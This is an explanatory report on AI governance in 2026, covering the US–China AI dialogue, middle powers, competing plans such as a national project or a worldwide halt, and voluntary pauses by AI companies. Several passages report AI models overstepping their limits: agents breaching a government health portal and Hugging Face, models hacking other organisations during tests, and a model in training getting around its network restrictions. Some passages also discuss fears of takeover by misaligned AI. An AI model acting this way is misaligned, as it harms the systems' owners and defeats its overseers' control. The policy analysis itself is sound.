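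A reporting channel would require both governments to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He added that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government might hesitate to report an accident that revealed a secret capability, or might disguise a deliberate attack as an accident.

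On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected to exchange methods with China for testing models before their release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

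Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reports.

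This promise would cover much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form, since VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Bessent also did not say what counts as involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but has little chance to notice a mistake. For the promise to do much to slow a crisis, the governments would first have to agree on how much time and information such an officer needs.

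The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So by December the two countries had regular contact on AI and a shared statement of concern, but their competition over chips had intensified. McGuire thought the September summit might already have achieved close to the most the relationship could support. Even so, the dialogue could eventually help address the weaknesses of deterrence, because officials who exchange testing methods may find it easier to agree on which capabilities would alarm them.

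### States that lead in neither models nor chips

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan don't have the leading AI models, but they have some bargaining power because the chip industry depends on their companies. Most countries lack this bargaining power, and US decisions can affect them directly. An American rule from November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies based in the United States are exempt, so a Brazilian company may find it easier to rent computing power from an American firm than to buy its own chips.

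Renting AI from a foreign supplier gives a country quick access to the best models, but the supplier can cut it off. Suppose this access is worth $10 billion a year to a country, an older model run on its own computers would be worth $8 billion, and suddenly losing access would cost $40 billion. Relying on the foreign supplier is worth an extra $2 billion a year, so it makes sense only if the yearly chance of being cut off is below 5%. The country could limit the damage from a cutoff by using foreign models for most work while keeping an older one ready for hospitals, banks and the electricity grid.

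If Mazarr and Agachi are right about wide use, a country that doesn't build a leading model can still do well by training its people and adapting its industries, much as many countries prospered from electricity without inventing the generator. But these measures would do little to protect it from a foreign state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Countries with land and cheap energy can gain investment, and perhaps a guaranteed share of the computing power, by inviting foreign companies to build data centres. But if the United States and China came to rely on threats of sabotage to deter each other's AI projects, those data centres could become targets, and the host country might have no say in the project that provoked the attack.

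Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed because they have fewer submarines on patrol. Britain keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times. If only one is on patrol, an adversary with a 50% chance of finding it has a 50% chance of removing that part of Britain's deterrent. If ten were on patrol, the chance of finding them all would be about 0.1%, assuming the chances were independent. Smaller powers may therefore need to spend more on hiding or multiplying their weapons well before the largest powers do, or rely more heavily on an ally.

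Several countries could pool their money to develop a model together. They would have more staff, chips and customers than any of them would have alone, but they would have to agree on who could use the model for military purposes. They may be able to gain influence sooner through their combined markets. VOA reports that Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, yet Australia has no place in the US–China incident channel. Australia could require any company that sells AI there to report such incidents to an Australian regulator. Companies might leave a single medium-sized country rather than comply, but if the European Union, India, Brazil and Australia all made the same demand, few large AI companies could ignore it.

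## Competing plans for the transition

A country such as Australia or Brazil could press for incident reports, join an allied AI project or support a worldwide halt. Which it should do depends on how it thinks the transition as a whole could go well. Researchers call this view a strategic vision. People with different visions can agree on the facts about chips, coups and submarines and still want opposite policies.

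### Two maps of the plans

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, which Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares nine visions for the transition. It rates each one on its feasibility and on how well it would deal with three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The visions differ in how much governments get involved, how centralised AI development is, and how states treat one another. The comparison is meant to help people find policies that would be useful under several visions.

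*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios, rates the danger in each, and argues for one plan. Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. They expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape human control and probably kill everyone.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
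|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings cover how dangerous each scenario would be, but not how hard it would be to bring about. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback of the halt. There is good reason to rate feasibility too, as Delaney and colleagues do, because a safe plan with little chance of adoption can be a worse choice than a mediocre one that governments would accept. The first column also depends on Barnett and Scher's belief that alignment may take decades. Someone who thought it would take a year would give the national project a much better rating.

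The two maps also cover slightly different dangers. Barnett and Scher count misuse by terrorists and other malicious or careless people as a core risk, but it isn't one of the three risks Delaney and colleagues focus on. This affects the comparison because light regulation and a national project differ more on misuse than on anything else in the table.

Most plans in this literature fall into five groups: light regulation, a national project, an international project, deterrence, and a coordinated slowdown or halt.

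### Plans that let development continue

Under light regulation, companies decide what to build, and governments add a few requirements such as security standards. This plan needs the least cooperation and brings economic benefits quickly. Each company guards against AI takeover by aligning its own models. Other states have less reason for alarm than if a rival government ran the work. Power is spread across several companies, although their executives and boards keep control of the technology.

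Light regulation relies on companies being careful enough while competing, and on defences keeping up with attacks. One proposal, defensive acceleration, would help defences keep up by investing heavily in defensive technology. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They also think light regulation can't last, because foreign states would steal the models and governments would step in once private companies had AI that could help design new weapons of mass destruction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would expect officials to have time to correct mistakes as they appeared.

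In a national project, the American government would take charge of AI development. Barnett and Scher base their version on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, though they admit they may have misrepresented others' positions. The government would first help companies protect their models and restrict exports. It would then combine development into one project, use AI to automate AI research, and try to build superintelligence before China could. If this worked, the United States could shut down rival projects and perhaps force other countries into an international system that it led.

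A single project can apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But it would be racing a foreign rival, which might attack to stop it, and its leaders would be well placed to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher list seven things that have to go right, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and turning a technical advantage into a decisive one. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be about 48% (0.9⁷). The chances are unlikely to be independent, since a large lead would also leave more time for safety, but the plan could still fail in many ways. Its supporters can reply that an authoritarian state might otherwise build superintelligence first.

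Several countries could instead build advanced AI together, sharing the benefits and removing the reason to race. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas, 2022) calls this the coalitional perspective. If all the leading states joined, they could take their time over alignment, and none of them would need to attack the project to avoid falling behind. The members would share control, but a single organisation would have the most powerful AI in the world, which would make that organisation worth capturing.

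An international project depends on its members trusting one another with the results and on none of them running a secret project. It could fail if a member copied the model and left, or if members couldn't agree on military uses. China might see a project that included only America and its allies as much like a better-funded national project.

### Plans that hold development back

Under deterrence, rival states keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt, as in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal. The main actors are intelligence services and armed forces. If the threats work, they slow AI development, give alignment researchers more time, and stop any one state from dominating the rest. Deterrence also raises the risk of war.

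Barnett and Scher point out that this plan requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. Rivals would also have to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it gave its owner a decisive advantage. That may be possible while the most capable models need many thousands of chips, but it would become harder if they needed far fewer. States might then have to cooperate so closely on monitoring that the arrangement would start to resemble an agreed halt.

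Barnett and Scher favour a halt. They divide the plan into two parts so that governments can start before agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The first is an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, which governments could build without committing to use it. The second is a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI, which would last, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely.

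Every country with large numbers of advanced chips would have to take part in a halt, above all the United States and China. A halt would lower the risk of takeover by giving researchers time, and the risk of war by ending the race. It would do less to prevent concentrated power, because an authority that can shut down computing projects around the world could abuse that ability. Barnett and Scher think careful design and control by several countries would reduce this risk. They also concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, and leave largely open how development would resume.

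A long halt gets harder to enforce if researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number needed halves every year. After ten years it would take about 98 chips, few enough to hide in an ordinary building. The agreement would have to restrict algorithm research as well as chips, or monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

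In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei raises a different difficulty, which is what researchers would do with the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to show the behaviour alignment researchers needed to study. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are good enough to learn from, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right about 2023, a later halt is worth more, as long as it doesn't come too late. Barnett and Scher would also accept a later halt, but they want the means to carry it out ready in advance.

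Amodei's own plan is a milder form of restraint. Companies would keep training models but limit how fast they improve them, so that safety work could keep up.

### The beliefs that decide between plans

Which plan a person favours may depend partly on how fast they expect AI to progress. Fast progress leaves little time to set up a treaty organisation or a joint laboratory. It also makes a small lead worth more, which strengthens the case for a national project but gives rivals more reason to sabotage it. Slow progress makes light regulation safer, because officials have more time to learn.

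The difficulty of alignment matters at least as much as speed. If alignment is easy, the big question is who controls the first superintelligence, and supporters of democracy have a reason to want a democratic country to win the race. If alignment is very hard, winning gains a country nothing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares three major plans by these two variables.

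A halt, an international project or a shared limit on the speed of AI development is possible only if countries can verify each other's compliance. Verification matters less for light regulation, which doesn't require commitments from foreign governments.

The more the leader in AI stands to gain, the stronger the case can be for conflicting plans. Delaney and colleagues describe this crux as how geopolitically transformative AI will be. If the leader gains only a somewhat richer economy, there is little reason for a national project and even less for sabotage. If the leader could dominate everyone else, there is much more reason both to try to win and to stop rivals from winning. There is also more need for an agreement and more temptation to cheat on it.

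### How a changed belief changes the plan

In a comment on his list of perspectives, Maas wrote that by default he preferred a mix of research, gradual technical work, adaptable institutions and building influence, because he was too uncertain to commit himself. If advanced AI were extremely close and alignment had a reasonable chance of success, he would switch to policies written specifically for advanced AI and to technical preparation for aligning the first such system. If alignment had almost no chance of success, he would switch to trying to delay or prevent advanced AI.

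A simple calculation shows how such a switch can happen. Let *f* be the chance that people lose control of superintelligence built in a hurry. Suppose a national project also carries a 15% chance of ending in war or tyranny. An attempted halt has a 50% chance of holding, and a halt that holds carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it collapses, the race resumes with more suspicion on all sides, so the chance of war or tyranny is 30% and the chance of losing control is still *f*. If these dangers are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is:

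- national project: 1 − 0.85(1 − *f*) = 0.15 + 0.85*f*
- attempted halt: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × [1 − 0.70(1 − *f*)] = 0.20 + 0.35*f*

The last column below repeats the second calculation for a halt that has only a 20% chance of holding.

| Chance of losing control (*f*) | National project | Halt with a 50% chance of holding | Halt with a 20% chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 22% | 29% |
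| 10% | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| 50% | 58% | 38% | 54% |

Someone who starts with *f* at 5% should prefer the national project. If new evidence raises *f* to 50%, she should prefer the halt, even if her views on China, tyranny and everything else stay the same. She should switch when *f* reaches 10% if the halt has a 50% chance of holding, or about 38% if it has a 20% chance. Research on verification can therefore change which plan is best even if nobody learns anything new about alignment.

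The numbers are invented, and other choices would move the switching points. But they help explain how two well-informed people can both fear takeover by AI and still disagree about a halt, perhaps because one of them thinks governments would cheat.

People don't always have to choose one plan. A commenter told Maas that he agreed with ten of the perspectives and that the field should pursue more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture is probably best given the current uncertainty, but pointed out that some plans interfere with each other. For instance, some call for talking openly to policymakers about AGI, while supporters of others would rather avoid the subject.

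### Goals that plans share and goals they dispute

Delaney and colleagues find that almost every vision benefits from better cybersecurity at AI developers. Under light regulation, security keeps dangerous models away from criminals. A national project needs it to protect its lead. Under a halt, it limits how many groups could secretly continue development with a stolen model.

Deterrence is a partial exception, because it relies on rivals seeing into one another's projects. If developers became almost impossible to spy on, each government might have to assume the worst. States could avoid this by combining strong security with agreed inspections, so that rivals could learn what a project was doing without being able to copy it.

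Knowing more about AI is useful under most plans. Barnett and Scher mark research on trends in the computing power needed for frontier AI as relevant to all four of their scenarios. They do the same for emergency plans for governments and companies. They think an Off Switch should also have wide support, since it would help against terrorism and unauthorised AI projects even if alignment turned out to be easy. But support may be narrower than they hope, because an Off Switch makes a halt easier and more likely, which gives people who think a halt would be a disaster some reason to oppose it.

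A larger American lead over China is much more divisive. A national project can't work without one, but Delaney and colleagues find that it looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve a balance of power between states, because it could provoke the rivalry those visions are meant to prevent. Amodei wants a lead because a country well ahead has room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stronger protection against model theft.

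His argument is strongest if the United States uses its lead to work on safety. China can't rely on that, because it can't tell whether an American lead is meant for caution or domination, and a later president could use it for either.

### Companies that slowed themselves down

Light regulation and Amodei's plan both depend, at least at first, on companies holding back when they could go faster. Several companies held back in 2026, though competition was strong and no law required it, which made the year an early test of voluntary restraint.

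Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Until February, it included a pledge to pause if Anthropic couldn't make the models safe enough. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead, much as the leader's does in the 2013 race model. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

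Employees of frontier AI companies then applied pressure through a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatures show that concern was widespread inside the companies, although most signatories gave up much less by signing than their employers would by slowing down.

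Incidents added to the pressure. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and by mid-September Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on models it intended to release, and had used the time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what its models did. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, but OpenAI later said it had restarted that run on 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier reinforcement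 learning for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training of its latest models after a model in training got around its network restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but soon released a successor.

Companies made real sacrifices when they paused, which is evidence against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible. But most of the pauses followed an embarrassing failure, when a company had good commercial and legal reasons to fix its systems anyway. They lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

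### Amodei's essay and the reaction to it

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei argued for a more deliberate approach and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

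He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because parts of such coordination are legally difficult.
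- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step matters for the other two because rivals have little reason to keep to a speed limit if nobody can tell who is breaking it.

The heads of rival companies responded warmly but promised little. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and said OpenAI would adopt similar evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply was a full endorsement of the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

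The US and Chinese governments, whose cooperation mattered most, were hostile to the proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for export controls made that accusation easy to make.

Some critics questioned whether the industry should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race leads to bad outcomes, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argued that most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies could save billions in training costs and keep selling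 what they already had. A slowdown could also bring regulation that hurt cheaper rivals.

A company can believe in a danger and still profit from the proposed remedy, so a profit motive doesn't show that the remedy is wrong. But it does make it unwise to let the leading companies write the rules. For example, a limit on the pace of AI development that applied equally to every company might keep today's leaders ahead for years.

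### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement in the tradition of light regulation. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

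Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord isn't legally enforceable for now, though its measures could later become law. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but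 did not sign.

Days later, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

The accord includes part of Amodei's first step, since outside evaluators would examine each company's controls. But it does not limit how fast companies improve their models, which was the purpose of his plan.

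### Where the plans stood in December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its successors without people), and pacing. He still rejected a full pause because he valued AI's benefits, believed companies could build powerful AI safely, and thought authoritarian states might build it first.

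He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Smaller research projects continued. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

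WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks of work in late 2026 equaled about twelve weeks at the old pace. But it would take almost nine such delays to gain one of the extra years Amodei had hoped for in September. A company only a few months ahead can't delay that long alone without losing its lead.

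Outsiders also have no good way to verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The company kept releasing new products in the meantime. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

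Anthropic voluntarily adopted a smaller rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Embedded evaluators were supposed to check such promises. Anthropic has begun working with them, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are not giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that risk reports will mean much if a company is determined to satisfy the letter of the law while evading its purpose. Amodei doesn't want the public to trust self-regulation alone. He opposes a federal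 law that would stop states from passing stricter rules or weaken companies' liability for harm.

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a cap would be closer to a halt than a speed limit is, because companies would have to stop at some level of ability until someone raised the cap, whereas a speed limit lets them reach any level eventually. Either would need an agreed way to measure ability, and a cap would also need someone with the authority to decide when to raise it.

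The White House kept to its voluntary approach. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will monitor its models' alignment. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Also in January, Anthropic will decide whether its safety work has gone far enough to start training its next model. The accord's deadlines do not limit how powerful that model may be, and missing one would not break the law.
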